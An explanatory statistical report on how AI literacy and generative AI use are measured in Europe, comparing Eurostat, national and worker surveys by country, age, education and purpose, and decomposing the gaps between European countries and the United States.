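| Not capable but call themselves skilled | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
| All who call themselves skilled | 58% | 78% |

In both countries, capable people are more likely to call themselves skilled, yet the share of people who do so is 20 points higher in the less capable country. Pollsters can partly correct for this by describing the same imaginary person to everyone and asking how skilled that person is. If Danes and Romanians rate that person differently, they are using different standards. Pollsters can't detect this difference from a single question about people's own skills.

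### Training at work

Training is easier to count than skill, and Article 4 makes it more relevant. In the Cedefop survey, about one in three workers used or interacted with AI tools at work, but only about 15% had received any AI training. Even if every trained worker also used AI, 18 of every 33 users, or more than half, would have had no training. The true share is probably higher, because some people train for tools they do not yet use.

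Low- and middle-skilled workers, older workers and women were the least likely to receive training. This may be partly because their jobs involve little AI, but it also means training tends to go to people who already have an advantage.

The figure does not show how many employers comply with Article 4 today. The same results were already on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform in February 2026, five months before lawmakers changed the obligation. Employers can also comply without formal courses, for example by providing material for self-study. And workers who watched a half-hour video count as trained whether or not they learned anything from it.

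### Testing what people know

The Eurobarometer, Eurostat and Cedefop surveys all rely on what people report about themselves. None of them tests respondents, for example by having them read a chatbot's summary of a court case and work out that the case does not exist. Their figures therefore cannot show how many Europeans would notice the mistake, or whether Danes would do so more often than Romanians. They also do not show whether people know enough about the particular systems they work with, which is what the legal definition is about.

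Tests of related skills give some reason for caution. One in five working-age adults in the EU struggles with reading and writing, according to the European Commission, and people who find a text hard to read will also find it hard to check. The Commission's July call for comments cites international tests showing that the digital skills of lower secondary pupils have declined over the past 10 to 15 years. These pupils grew up with smartphones, so using a technology for years evidently does not guarantee skill with it.

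The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy directly in the 2029 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. Pupils are to work through tasks in a simulated online environment and judge how far they can trust what they find. The results of the 2025 round were due in September 2026. On the same timetable, the first results on AI literacy would arrive in autumn 2030 at the earliest, and they would cover only people born in 2013 or later.

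## Who used generative AI in 2025: Eurostat's household survey

Use of generative AI has risen since the 2025 survey that produced the 32.7% figure, at least in Spain. There, 54.8% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months, 16.9 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the national statistical institute's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (INE, 2026), published in November.

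Other countries have seen similar rises. Norway's figures below come from a report by the public broadcaster NRK, *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026). Latvia's and Finland's come from their national statistical offices, in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026) and Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026).

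| Country | Who counts | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | People aged 16 to 79 | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% | 23.1 |
| Finland | People aged 16 to 89 | 41% | 58% | 17 |
| Spain | People aged 16 to 74 | 37.9% | 54.8% | 16.9 |

There is no EU-wide figure for 2026 yet. Eurostat's table still contained only 2025 data on 26 October 2026, according to *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026). If the EU gained 15 to 17 points, as Norway, Spain and Finland did, its rate would now be 48% to 50%. That is a rough guess, because all four countries in the table were already above the EU average in 2025, and countries with low use may have gained less.

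The 2025 results are therefore out of date as a measure of how many Europeans use generative AI, but they are still the only official figures for comparing users across the whole EU.

### How the survey works

The national statistical institutes that run the survey for Eurostat questioned about 12,000 people per country on average in 2025, but some samples are much smaller. Statistics Denmark's *Digital behaviour*, a page about the Danish part of the survey, reports about 3,200 interviews in 2026. With that sample size, the margin of error for a share of 48% is about 1.7 percentage points. If Estonia interviewed about as many people, the margin of error for the difference between the two countries is about 2.4 points.

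Our World in Data lists "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers to the question on use. The survey also covered what people used the tools for and non-users' main reason for not using them.

Eurostat describes the period covered as either the three months before the interview or the first quarter of the year. Under the first definition, a student who first used ChatGPT in May 2025 would count as a user if interviewed in June but not in April.

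Eurostat's upper age limit of 74 raises the figures. Its 2025 rate for Finland is 46%, whereas the Finnish statistics office, which includes people up to 89, reports 41% for the same year. Only 4% of Finns aged 75 to 89 had used generative AI in 2025, and slightly more than one in ten in 2026. In Norway, raising the limit from 74 to 79 lowers the 2025 rate from 56% to 54%. Eurostat's figure of 32.7% would therefore be somewhat too high for all Europeans, including the very old.

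National releases can also differ from Eurostat's figures because they leave out people who don't use the internet. CSO's *Generative AI*, a release from Ireland's statistical office, gives 42% for 2025, but this is a share of people who had used the internet in the previous three months, with no upper age limit. Latvia's 58.2% is also a share of internet users. Since 94.3% of Latvians use the internet regularly, it corresponds to about 55% of all Latvians, almost the same as Spain's rate.

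### The national ranking

The table shows Eurostat's 2025 rates of generative AI use for 17 EU countries and five others. Watanabe gives most of them to one decimal place, and Cyprus Mail reports the Serbian figure.

| Country | Used generative AI in the last three months |
|---|---|
| Norway (outside the EU) | 56% |
| Denmark | 48.4% |
| Switzerland (outside the EU) | 47% |
| Estonia | 46.6% |
| Malta | 46.5% |
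| Finland | 46% |
| Cyprus | 44.2% |
| Greece | 44.1% |
| Austria | 39.4% |
| Portugal | 38.7% |
| Spain | 37.9% |
| Slovenia | 37.6% |
| Lithuania | 36.9% |
| Czechia | 35.4% |
| Latvia | 33.4% |
| **EU** | **32.7%** |
| Hungary | 29.6% |
| Bulgaria | 22.5% |
| North Macedonia (outside the EU) | 22.0% |
| Italy | 19.9% |
| Serbia (outside the EU) | 18.6% |
| Romania | 17.8% |
| Turkey (outside the EU) | 17.2% |

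Denmark's 1.8-point lead over Estonia could be due to chance, and Estonia, Malta and Finland are practically level. The 30.6-point gap between Denmark and Romania is too large to plausibly be the result of sampling error. Commercial polls show a much smaller gap between the two countries, or even reverse their order, because of how pollsters find respondents.

Southern European countries are spread across the ranking. Greece and Cyprus are within 5 percentage points of Denmark, and Portugal and Spain are above the EU average, while Italy is close to the bottom. National wealth does not fully explain the ranking, because Italy is much richer than Bulgaria but has a lower rate.

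### Age

Use of generative AI in the EU fell steadily with age in 2025, from 64% among 16-to-24-year-olds to 7% among 65-to-74-year-olds.

Many young people use generative AI even in some countries with middling overall rates. Business Forum, a Romanian news site, reports that Greece has the highest rate among young people, at 83.5%, followed by Estonia at 82.8% and Czechia at 78.5%. *3 ud af 4 unge bruger generativ AI* (2025), from the Danish statistical office, Danmarks Statistik, puts Denmark lower, at 77%. Denmark's first place in the EU overall is presumably due to its older residents. Among people aged 65 to 74, 15% of Danes had used generative AI, about twice the EU share.

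In Latvia, middle-aged people account for much of the growth since then. The table shows the share of internet users in five age groups who used AI.

| Age | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 72.7% | 91.3% | 18.6 |
| 35 to 44 | 44.1% | 70.2% | 26.1 |
| 45 to 54 | 27.0% | 56.1% | 29.1 |
| 55 to 64 | 12.1% | 36.8% | 24.7 |
| 65 to 74 | 5.7% | 18.4% | 12.7 |

In Latvia, the gap in AI use between young and old widened from 2025 to 2026 in percentage points but narrowed as a ratio. The youngest group's lead over the oldest grew from 67 to 73 points. But the youngest were 13 times as likely as the oldest to use AI in 2025, and only 5 times as likely in 2026. Comparisons between education groups also depend on which measure is used.

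### Education, sex and income

In the EU, 49% of people with a high level of formal education, such as a university degree, used generative AI, compared with 26% of people with a medium level and 22% of people with a low level. Adăscăliței analysed the same data in a February 2026 working paper for Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. According to Watanabe's summary, Adăscăliței describes education as a strong predictor of use and finds a threshold at higher education. The figures fit that description, since use rises much more between medium and high education than between low and medium.

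The gap in use between people with low and medium education is small partly because of how Eurostat classifies them. It goes by the highest level a person has completed, so a 17-year-old still at school counts as having low education, as does a 70-year-old who left school at 14. Pupils use generative AI a great deal, which raises the rate for the low-education group even though older people with little schooling hardly use it.

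A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 85% of pupils and 10% of older adults with low education use generative AI. In a country where pupils make up half of the low-education group, the group's rate is

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 10% = 47.5%

In a country where they make up only a tenth of it, the rate is

0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 10% = 17.5%

Pupils behave the same way in both countries, and so do older adults, yet the countries' overall rates differ by 30 points. Eurostat's data include differences this large.

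| Country | All | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.8% |
| Estonia | 46.6% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Latvia | 33.4% | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Lithuania | 36.9% | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Greece | 44.1% | 18.9% | 66.4% |
| Malta | 46.5% | 14.9% | 71.5% |
| Portugal | 38.7% | 14.6% | 63.4% |

In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, people with low education used generative AI more than the population as a whole. In Czechia, the low- and high-education groups were both well above the national rate of 35.4%, so the medium-education group must have been below it. In Greece, Malta and Portugal, the low-education group presumably includes many more older people who left school early.

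Watanabe suggests that the large number of young people explains the results in the four countries, but did not test this. The median rate among students, 85.5% in the 15 countries with usable data, supports the explanation. Latvia's statistical office explains a similar result the same way. In 2026, 26.8% of Latvian internet users with low education had checked whether something they saw online was true, compared with 19.8% of those with medium education. The office points out that the low-education group includes people from age 16 who are still in secondary school.

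Readers can avoid the problem by comparing people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished their education. Eurostat publishes figures for this age group, as the codes in *Individuals* (2026), the European Institute for Gender Equality's copy of Eurostat's table, show.

The difference between the sexes was small by comparison, with 35% of men and 30% of women using generative AI. According to Eurofound's paper, this gap is smaller than the gender gaps in earlier waves of technology. In Finland, the gap depends on education. In 2026, 62% of Finnish men and slightly more than half of Finnish women used generative AI. The gap was clear among people with only basic schooling, but there was hardly any among people with higher education, 70% of whom used it.

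Euronews (2026) reports that people in the highest-income households were the main users of generative AI in 22 EU countries. In Belgium and Slovakia, use was highest among people in the poorest households, possibly because students often have little money. Ireland was the only country where people with low education used the tools most.

Each of these comparisons covers only one characteristic. Graduates are on average younger than people with little schooling and more likely to have desk jobs, so the gap between 49% and 22% does not show the effect of education itself. Eurofound's paper describes the data without separating these influences.

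### Purposes and denominators

In 2025, 25.1% of people in the EU reported using generative AI for private purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education, meaning school or university. These shares add up to 49.6%, more than the 32.7% who used generative AI at all, because many people used it for more than one purpose. Users reported about 1.5 purposes each on average.

Countries rank differently for private use and use at work. Cyprus (43.1%) and Greece (40.9%) had the highest rates of private use, according to Markeviciute. *AI use at work in Europe* (Yanatma, 2026) reports that Malta had the EU's highest rate at work (29.6%), followed by Denmark (27.2%) and the Netherlands (26.6%). Norway (35.4%) and Switzerland (34.4%), which are outside the EU, had higher rates. Among the EU's largest economies, the rate at work was 18.4% in France, 17.9% in Spain, 15.8% in Germany and 8% in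 Italy. National differences in use at work depend a lot on which jobs people hold and what employers provide.

In Cyprus 44.2% of people used generative AI and 43.1% used it for private purposes, which means about 98% of users reported private use. In Malta and Norway nearly two-thirds of users also used it for work, compared with fewer than a third in Romania.

The 15.1% is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including pensioners, students and people without a job, so the share of workers who use AI must be higher. That 15.1% makes up 46% of AI users.

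Eurostat publishes each figure with three possible denominators: all people, people who used the internet in the last three months, and people who used generative AI. The results can look contradictory. The Brussels Times reports that 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI for formal education, while Eurostat's own article has 62% for the same age group and purpose. Both are right. The 39.3% is a share of all young people, of whom 63.8% used generative AI for any purpose, so the share among young users is

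39.3 / 63.8 = 0.616

or 62%. Out of 1,000 young people, 638 used generative AI and 393 used it for school or university.

Eurostat's article says that over 50% of "people" in all the main working-age groups from 25 to 64 use AI for work. "People" here must mean people who use AI. Those aged 25 to 64 make up well over half of the population aged 16 to 74, so if the figure covered everyone in those groups, the overall rate of use for work would be far above 15.1%.

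News reports have also made the opposite mistake. Cyprus Mail wrote that 9.4% "of users" relied on generative AI for formal education, but 9.4% is the share of all people, and the share of users is about 29%. Eurostat found that about four in ten young people used AI for education, but Euronews reported that roughly four in ten were "more likely" than the general population to do so.

The latest national results suggest that private use has grown fastest. In Latvia, private use rose from 28.0% to 53.0% of internet users between 2025 and 2026, while work use rose from 15.5% to 24.8% and educational use from 8.2% to 12.6%. The share of Finns who used generative AI in their free time almost doubled, to 42%. INE's *TIC en los hogares 2026* (2026) puts private use in Spain at 48.7%, work use at 27.6%, and use for formal education at 22.7%.

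### Why people did not use it

Among people who did not use generative AI, 64% felt no need for it, 14% were unsure how to use the tools, 9% had not been aware of them, and 7% had concerns about privacy or security.

About two-thirds of people aged 16 to 74 were non-users, so the 9% of non-users who were unaware of the tools were about 6% of that age group, and the 14% who did not know how to use them were about 9%. Even if all of them had taken a course and become users, the EU rate would have risen only to about 48%.

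The 7% understates how many people worry about privacy, because the survey recorded only each person's main reason for not using the tools. The figure leaves out people who worried about privacy but mainly saw no need for the tools, as well as people who used them despite such worries.

People can also answer "no need" for different reasons. A retired bricklayer may have looked at ChatGPT and found no use for it, while an accountant who has never tried it may not know that it could help with her letters. The rise in use between 2025 and 2026 suggests that many people who felt no need in 2025 have since changed their minds.

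Non-users in Latvia gave much the same reasons in 2026 as non-users across the EU had in 2025, though this is hard to see in the Latvian statistical office's release. It reports that 41.8% of internet users did not use AI, and lists their reasons as no need (27.4%), lack of knowledge (7.2%), not having heard of it (2.5%), privacy and security (1.3%) and ethics (1.1%). These add up to 39.5%, close to 41.8%, so they are evidently shares of all internet users. Among non-users alone, about 66% felt no need and 17% lacked knowledge, compared with 64% and 14% in the EU.

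### The Hungarian figures

Hungary's overall rate of 29.6% confirms that something is wrong with its published shares by purpose (2.12% for private use, 1.31% for work and 0.62% for formal education). Together these cover at most 4.05% of Hungarians, so at least 86% of Hungarian users have no recorded purpose. In the EU as a whole, the three shares add up to much more than the overall rate.

Private use makes up 52% of the three Hungarian shares combined, work 32% and education 15%, compared with 51%, 30% and 19% in the EU. These figures do not support one possible explanation, that Hungarians admit to using AI but don't say what they use it for. If that were true, they should be more secretive about work and school, where AI can get them into trouble, than about asking for a recipe at home.

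The ratio of private to work use in Hungary is nearly normal, but both figures are far too low. If Hungarian users had the same habits as other European users, about 23% of Hungarians would have reported private use and about 14% use for work. Both published figures are roughly a tenth of that. A fault in the data would produce this pattern if, for example, only about one in ten Hungarian users had answered the questions about what they used AI for, and missing answers had been counted as "no". It is unclear what actually went wrong.

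Eurostat does not appear to have explained or corrected the figures. Its April 2026 article does not mention them. Eurostat revised the table on 5 June 2026, but the known effects of revisions are small. For example, use by highly educated people in the EU is 49.0% in Watanabe's download, compared with 48.7% in Eurostat's March 2026 statistical report, *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union*.

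Other surveys also make the low shares implausible. D&T's *AI at Work* (2025) reports that in a July 2025 survey of 1,000 Hungarians by the Budapest research institute GKI, 36% used AI at least moderately often for work and 42% for private purposes. These results are higher than Eurostat's overall rate, so the two surveys clearly differ in method or in what they count as AI, but that could not explain a gap between 2% and 42%. Urfi's *40 alatt mindenki használ mesterséges intelligenciát* (2026) describes a newer poll by the firm Medián, which found that practically all Hungarians under 40 use AI, as do about a quarter of those over 65. Microsoft's estimates of AI use for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Gondola's *Magyarország MI-használatban az élen áll a visegrádi országok között* (2026), put Hungary slightly ahead of Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

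Press rankings of AI use by purpose that put Hungary last are therefore unreliable. Markeviciute ranked Hungary last for both private use and work, and Yanatma, two months later, used its 1.3% at work as the low end of a range across 33 countries. Without Hungary, the lowest EU rates are Romania's 5.2% at work and Italy's 12.8% for private use. Excluding Hungary also narrows the gap between countries, since Malta's rate at work is about 23 times Hungary's published rate but less than 6 times Romania's.

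The fault probably has little effect on the EU averages. Hungary has about 2% of the EU's population, so replacing its shares with more plausible ones would raise the EU average for private use by less than half a percentage point and the average for work use by about a quarter of a point.

### Comparison with the early internet

New technologies usually reach educated people first, and this pattern was strong for the internet. Watanabe asks whether generative AI has spread more evenly. Watanabe compares the two technologies at a similar level of overall use, because comparing them a fixed number of years after launch would mix up how quickly each spread with how unequally.

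For each country, he takes the share of people who used generative AI in 2025 and looks for the year in which the share who used the internet was closest to it. The two rates must lie within 5 points of each other. Both come from Eurostat's household survey and refer to the last three months. He then measures the gap between people with high and low education in two ways:

gap in points = *h* − *l*

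gap as a log ratio = ln( *h* / *l* )

where *h* and *l* are the rates of use among people with high and low education, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm is 0 when the two groups use the technology equally and grows as the ratio between them grows.

Spain is a typical case. In 2025, 37.9% of people there used generative AI. Internet use in Spain was closest to that level in 2003, at 36.6%. That year, 71.2% of highly educated Spaniards and 14.9% of those with low education used the internet, a gap of 56.3 points. For generative AI, the rates were 50.6% and 20.2%, a gap of 30.4 points. The ratio between the groups was also smaller, at 2.5 instead of 4.8.

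Sixteen of 35 countries had a matching year, between 2003 and 2010. In 15 of them, the gap in points was smaller for generative AI than for the internet, with a median change of −27.6 points. For the internet, the median gap had been 56.4 points, about twice the 28.6 points for generative AI.

The ratio was smaller in 13 of the 16 countries. If chance alone decided the direction in each country, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. But the result weakens when some countries are excluded. Five countries matched in the first year for which they had internet data. Without them the count is 9 of 11, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided rises to more than 6%. When Watanabe required the rates to lie within 2.5 points, the count fell to 7 of 10, and the probability rose to about a third.

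The gap in percentage points and the ratio can also lead to opposite conclusions. In Malta, 71.5% of people with high education and 14.9% of those with low education used generative AI in 2025. For internet use in 2007, the figures were 91.6% and 28.4%. The gap was smaller for generative AI (56.6 points, compared with 63.2), but the ratio was higher (4.8, compared with 3.2).

Even for the gap in points, the size of the change is uncertain because Europeans are better educated now than in the 2000s. If 75% of graduates and 28% of everyone else use a technology, overall use is 35% in a country where graduates are 15% of the population and 44% in one where they are 35%. Matching countries by overall use alone can therefore pair years in which graduates and everyone else were at different stages of adoption. Two checks that account for education gave median changes of only −10.0 and −11.5 points,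 though they covered just eight and seven countries.

Pupils do not seem to explain the whole result. When Watanabe compared only people aged 25 to 54, the gap was smaller for generative AI in all 12 countries he could match, by a median of 21.7 points. Newer technologies do not always spread more evenly, however. When he compared internet banking with the internet in the same way, he found a larger ratio for banking in 12 of 15 countries and no clear difference in points.

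The 16 countries in the study are not representative of Europe. Most are in southern and eastern Europe, where the internet spread late. Denmark, Germany, France, Italy and eight other EU members are left out because they have no matching year. Their internet use was already well above the 2025 level of generative AI use when the data began. Watanabe also had only one year of data on generative AI. He does not present the study as pre-registered, because he wrote his analysis plan after seeing some of the figures and did not publish it.

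The change appears smaller in American evidence. Watanabe cites a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that generative AI first spread across education groups in the United States in much the same way as the personal computer. But they compared the technologies by time since launch, so their finding does not contradict Watanabe's.

His result also concerns only whether people had used generative AI at least once in three months, so the gap in regular or skilled use could be much larger.

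## AI at work: surveys of workers and what explains national gaps

Eurostat's 15.1% is a share of the whole population, but three other surveys cover only people in work. In those surveys, the share who use AI in their jobs ranges from 12% to 52%.

### Three surveys, three levels

The European Working Conditions Survey covers the most countries. Interviewers for the EU agency Eurofound spoke face to face with a random sample of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024, mostly in the first half of the year. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used their answers to find that 12% used generative AI at work. National rates ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, and were generally higher in northern and western Europe than in the south and east.

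For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers online in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of American and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the six European countries, the rate ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

The highest figures come from the European Central Bank's (ECB) Consumer Expectations Survey, which questions about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 26% of workers used AI in their jobs in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The ECB published the figures in August 2026 in a blog post by Sondermann and two colleagues (*AI adoption and the productivity promise*, 2026).

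A second ECB post, by Meyer and two colleagues (*AI, jobs and prices*, 2026), followed in November. According to a Greek news report on the post (iefimerida, *ΕΚΤ*, 2026), 44% of workers used AI at least once a week in August 2026, and about 18% used it daily. The 52% figure is higher because it also includes people who use AI less than once a week (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026).

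| | European Working Conditions Survey | Bick and colleagues | ECB Consumer Expectations Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Mostly first half of 2024 | 19 January to 2 February 2026 | 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Where | 35 European countries | Germany, UK, France, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden and US | 11 euro area countries |
| Who | People in work, including the self-employed | People aged 18 to 67 who were at work in the previous week | People in work |
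| How many | About 36,600 | About 3,000 per country | Part of a monthly sample of about 20,000 |
| Kind of AI | AI that helps with complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, such as ChatGPT | Generative AI | AI |
| Share using it | 12% | 32% in Europe, 43% in the US | 26%, then 41%, then 52% |

### Why the levels differ

The surveys' dates explain part of the difference. In the ECB's survey, use doubled in two years. If it had also doubled across the 35 countries of the Working Conditions Survey, the share would have risen from 12% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, still well below 32% and 52%. The ECB's figure for 2024 was already more than twice the Working Conditions Survey's. A few months may account for some of that gap, because use was rising quickly. Henseke cites British surveys in which the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the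 second quarter of 2024.

The wording of the questions also differs. The Working Conditions Survey asked about "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", naming ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. A secretary who has ChatGPT shorten her emails might not count that as a complex mental task. Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Press reports on the ECB's results refer to AI in general, so the ECB figures may include other kinds of AI, such as translation software.

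Neither the Working Conditions Survey nor Bick and colleagues specified a period, so respondents had to decide whether a single attempt months earlier counted as use. The period can make a large difference. Bick and colleagues cite an Italian household survey from April 2024 in which 36.7% of people had used AI in the past 12 months, but only 20.1% in the past month. The European Commission (2025) reported that 30% of the more than 70,000 workers surveyed by the EU's Joint Research Centre used AI tools. According to Henseke, this counted anyone who had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in 12 months, and that long period probably raised the figure.

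The order of survey questions also affects how many people report using AI. In 2025, Bick and colleagues asked people whether they used generative AI only if they had first said they had heard of it. In a later experiment, they asked a randomly chosen group about use first, and more people in that group reported using it. Some respondents may have claimed never to have heard of AI to avoid further questions. Bick and colleagues reweighted their earlier respondents to correct for this.

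Differences in the countries covered explain less of the gap between the surveys than one might expect. The Working Conditions Survey includes several Balkan countries outside the EU, where few people use AI at work. But when Henseke looked only at employees in the EU, in private firms of the size and type that Eurostat's enterprise survey covers, still only 13.8% used AI at work. The ECB's survey leaves out Denmark, where AI use is high, but also Romania, where it is low.

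The remaining factor is how the surveys found their respondents. Bick and colleagues recruited theirs from a commercial online panel and used quotas and weights to match each country's workforce. They have some evidence that this works. In the United States, an earlier round of their survey found about as many ChatGPT users as a survey that drew random addresses and included people without internet access.

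Bick and colleagues compared their rates of AI use among workers aged 25 to 64 with those from Eurostat's household survey. The rates differed by only 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy.

An undercount by Eurostat may explain part of the Italian difference. In the Italian household survey of April 2024, 20.1% of people had used AI in the past month. About a year later, Eurostat found that only 19.9% had used generative AI in the past three months. The longer period and later date should both have made Eurostat's figure clearly higher, so it is probably too low. Italy may still belong near the bottom of the ranking, since it also came last among the seven countries in Bick and colleagues' survey.

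### Which comparisons are safe

Differences between countries are most reliable when one survey asks everyone the same question at about the same time. Bick and colleagues surveyed roughly 3,000 people per country, so the 11-point gap they found between Italy and the UK is far too large to be due to chance. The Working Conditions Survey averaged a little over 1,000 interviews per country, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points for a rate of 25%. That is precise enough to distinguish Luxembourg's rate from Bosnia and Herzegovina's, but not to distinguish between countries with similar rates.

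Comparing figures from different surveys can reverse the order of countries. When Bick and colleagues asked workers in Europe and the United States the same question, the Europeans were 11 points behind. Yet the ECB's figure for euro area workers, 52%, is higher than Bick and colleagues' 43% for Americans.

Growth over time is also safest to measure within one survey, but the surveys differ on its size. The ECB found an 11-point rise between 2025 and 2026. In Bick and colleagues' survey, use in Germany, France and Italy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points from May–June 2025 to the following winter. The margin of error for the change in a single country is about 2 points, so chance alone cannot explain the difference between the two surveys. Official figures are closer to the ECB's, with use for work rising by between 9 and 10 points in both Spain and Latvia from 2025 to 2026. Uptake may have sped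 up after January 2026, when Bick and colleagues asked their questions.

The share of workers who use AI also doesn't show how much they use it. Bick and colleagues estimate that American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using generative AI in early 2026. This was roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap in hours is wider than the gap in users because American users also spend more time using AI.

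Workers seem to be poor judges of how common AI is. According to Business Quarter, respondents to the ECB's survey expected 46% of people in their sector to use AI within five years, up from 34% a year earlier. Yet 52% of workers in the same survey already used it. Some respondents may have been thinking only of regular users, but 44% of workers already used AI weekly.

### How much the mix of jobs and workers explains

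The same kinds of people tend to use AI at work in all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. On average, use is 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without one, 14 points higher among workers aged up to 45 than among older workers, and 4 points higher among men than among women. More than half of workers in computing and mathematical jobs use AI in every country, compared with fewer than 27% in personal services such as hairdressing. Use also rises with the size of the workplace. In the United States, it is 26% in workplaces with fewer than 10 employees and 53% in those with more than 250.

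A country with many programmers and large offices will therefore have more AI users than one with many waiters and small shops. This composition effect appears even if programmers and waiters each use AI as much in one country as in the other.

Suppose that 60% of desk workers and 10% of other workers use AI in two countries. In the first, half of all jobs are desk jobs, and in the second only 30% are. The national rates are

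first country: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

second country: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

The mix of jobs alone produces the 10-point gap.

In reality, people in the same kind of job also behave differently from country to country. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists developed to study wage gaps, splits a difference between two averages into a part that comes from composition and a remainder. For a European country and the United States, it is

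gap = Σ (*s*ₑ − *s*ᵤ) × *r*ᵤ + Σ *s*ₑ × (*r*ₑ − *r*ᵤ)

where *s* is the share of workers in each group, *r* is the rate of AI use in that group, and the small letters stand for the European country (e) and the US (u). The first sum is the composition effect: how far the European country would be from the US if each group used AI at the American rate. The second sum is what remains because the groups themselves behave differently.

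Now suppose that only 50% of desk workers in the second country use AI, so its national rate is 22% and the gap is −13 points. If the first country plays the part of the US, the composition effect is

(0.3 − 0.5) × 60 + (0.7 − 0.5) × 10 = −10

and the remainder is

0.3 × (50 − 60) + 0.7 × (10 − 10) = −3

Composition accounts for 10 of the 13 points, or 77%, but this result depends on which country's rates the researcher uses as the standard. With the second country's rates, composition would account for 8 points, or 62%.

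Bick and colleagues print the formula with the American shares in both sums. In the example, that would make the remainder −5, and the two parts would add up to −15 instead of −13. This does not affect their estimate of the composition effect, which comes from the first sum.

They also consider education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size together. They use a regression, rather than simple rates for each group, to estimate how much each characteristic adds to the chance of using AI when the others are equal.

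The average gap between the six European countries and the US was 10.9 points among employees in the 2025 and 2026 surveys combined. Differences in workforce composition accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%, of the gap. Two-thirds of this 6.1-point portion came from occupation, industry and workplace size, and one-third from age, education and sex.

Countries vary widely around this average. Differences in the mix of workers and jobs accounted for the entire gap in AI use between Sweden and the US. British workers, however, would use AI even less than they do now if the UK had the American mix.

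### Employers' encouragement

Prices do not seem to explain the rest of the gap. When Bick and colleagues wrote their paper, a basic paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in the US and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and free versions were available in all seven countries.

Americans were 18% to 68% more likely than workers in the six European countries to use AI for their jobs, but only 11% to 41% more likely to use it outside work. Something about workplaces therefore seems to widen the gap.

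Bick and colleagues looked first at how firms manage their staff. They built an index from employees' answers about whether their workplace links rewards to individual performance, promotes people for performance instead of length of service, and acts when someone consistently performs poorly. Employees who scored one standard deviation higher, a typical distance from the average, were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The average score was highest in the US.

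They also asked whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, provided AI tools and offered AI training. Encouragement made the largest difference, as the rates for employees without AI training show.

| What the employer provided | Employees who used AI |
|---|---|
| Neither encouragement nor tools | 10% |
| Tools only | 21% |
| Encouragement only | 47% |

When Bick and colleagues compared employees of similar age, education, occupation and industry, encouragement and tools still predicted AI use. Training and the management index no longer predicted use once they accounted for encouragement and tools. The result for the index suggests that management matters for AI use mainly because firms that reward performance are also more likely to encourage the use of AI and pay for it.

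In the US, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools to use AI, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees had no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 44% of Americans.

When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to the decomposition, encouragement and composition together accounted for more than 95% of the gap with the US in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in the UK. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% on average.

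That 80% can't be added to the 55% that the first calculation attributed to composition, because it leaves only about a fifth of the gap for composition and everything else. Much of the apparent effect of occupation or workplace size must therefore overlap with that of encouragement, presumably because large firms and firms with many desk jobs promote AI more.

Encouragement also helps predict which individuals use AI. Within each country, personal characteristics, occupation, industry and workplace size explained 16% to 19% of the variation in AI use between employees. Adding encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%.

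Workers expect more from training than these results suggest. Cyprus Mail reports that about half of the workers in the ECB's survey thought they would be more likely to take up AI if they were better trained and had a clearer idea of its uses. But 41% of non-users said they were not interested in AI, and about a third said it was irrelevant to their current tasks. Training may do little for people who see no use for AI, but it may help existing users work better, which a count of users would not measure.

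### Exposure, computers and training

Bick and colleagues studied six European countries, but none in eastern Europe, where some of the lowest rates of AI use are. Henseke's analysis covers all 35 countries in the Working Conditions Survey and starts from how useful generative AI could be in each occupation.

For this he used an index of exposure. Its developers had AI models rate whether tools like ChatGPT could substantially reduce the time particular tasks take, and combined the ratings with data on how often workers perform those tasks. IT and legal professionals are among the most exposed, while refuse workers and kitchen assistants are among the least. Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone there uses it.

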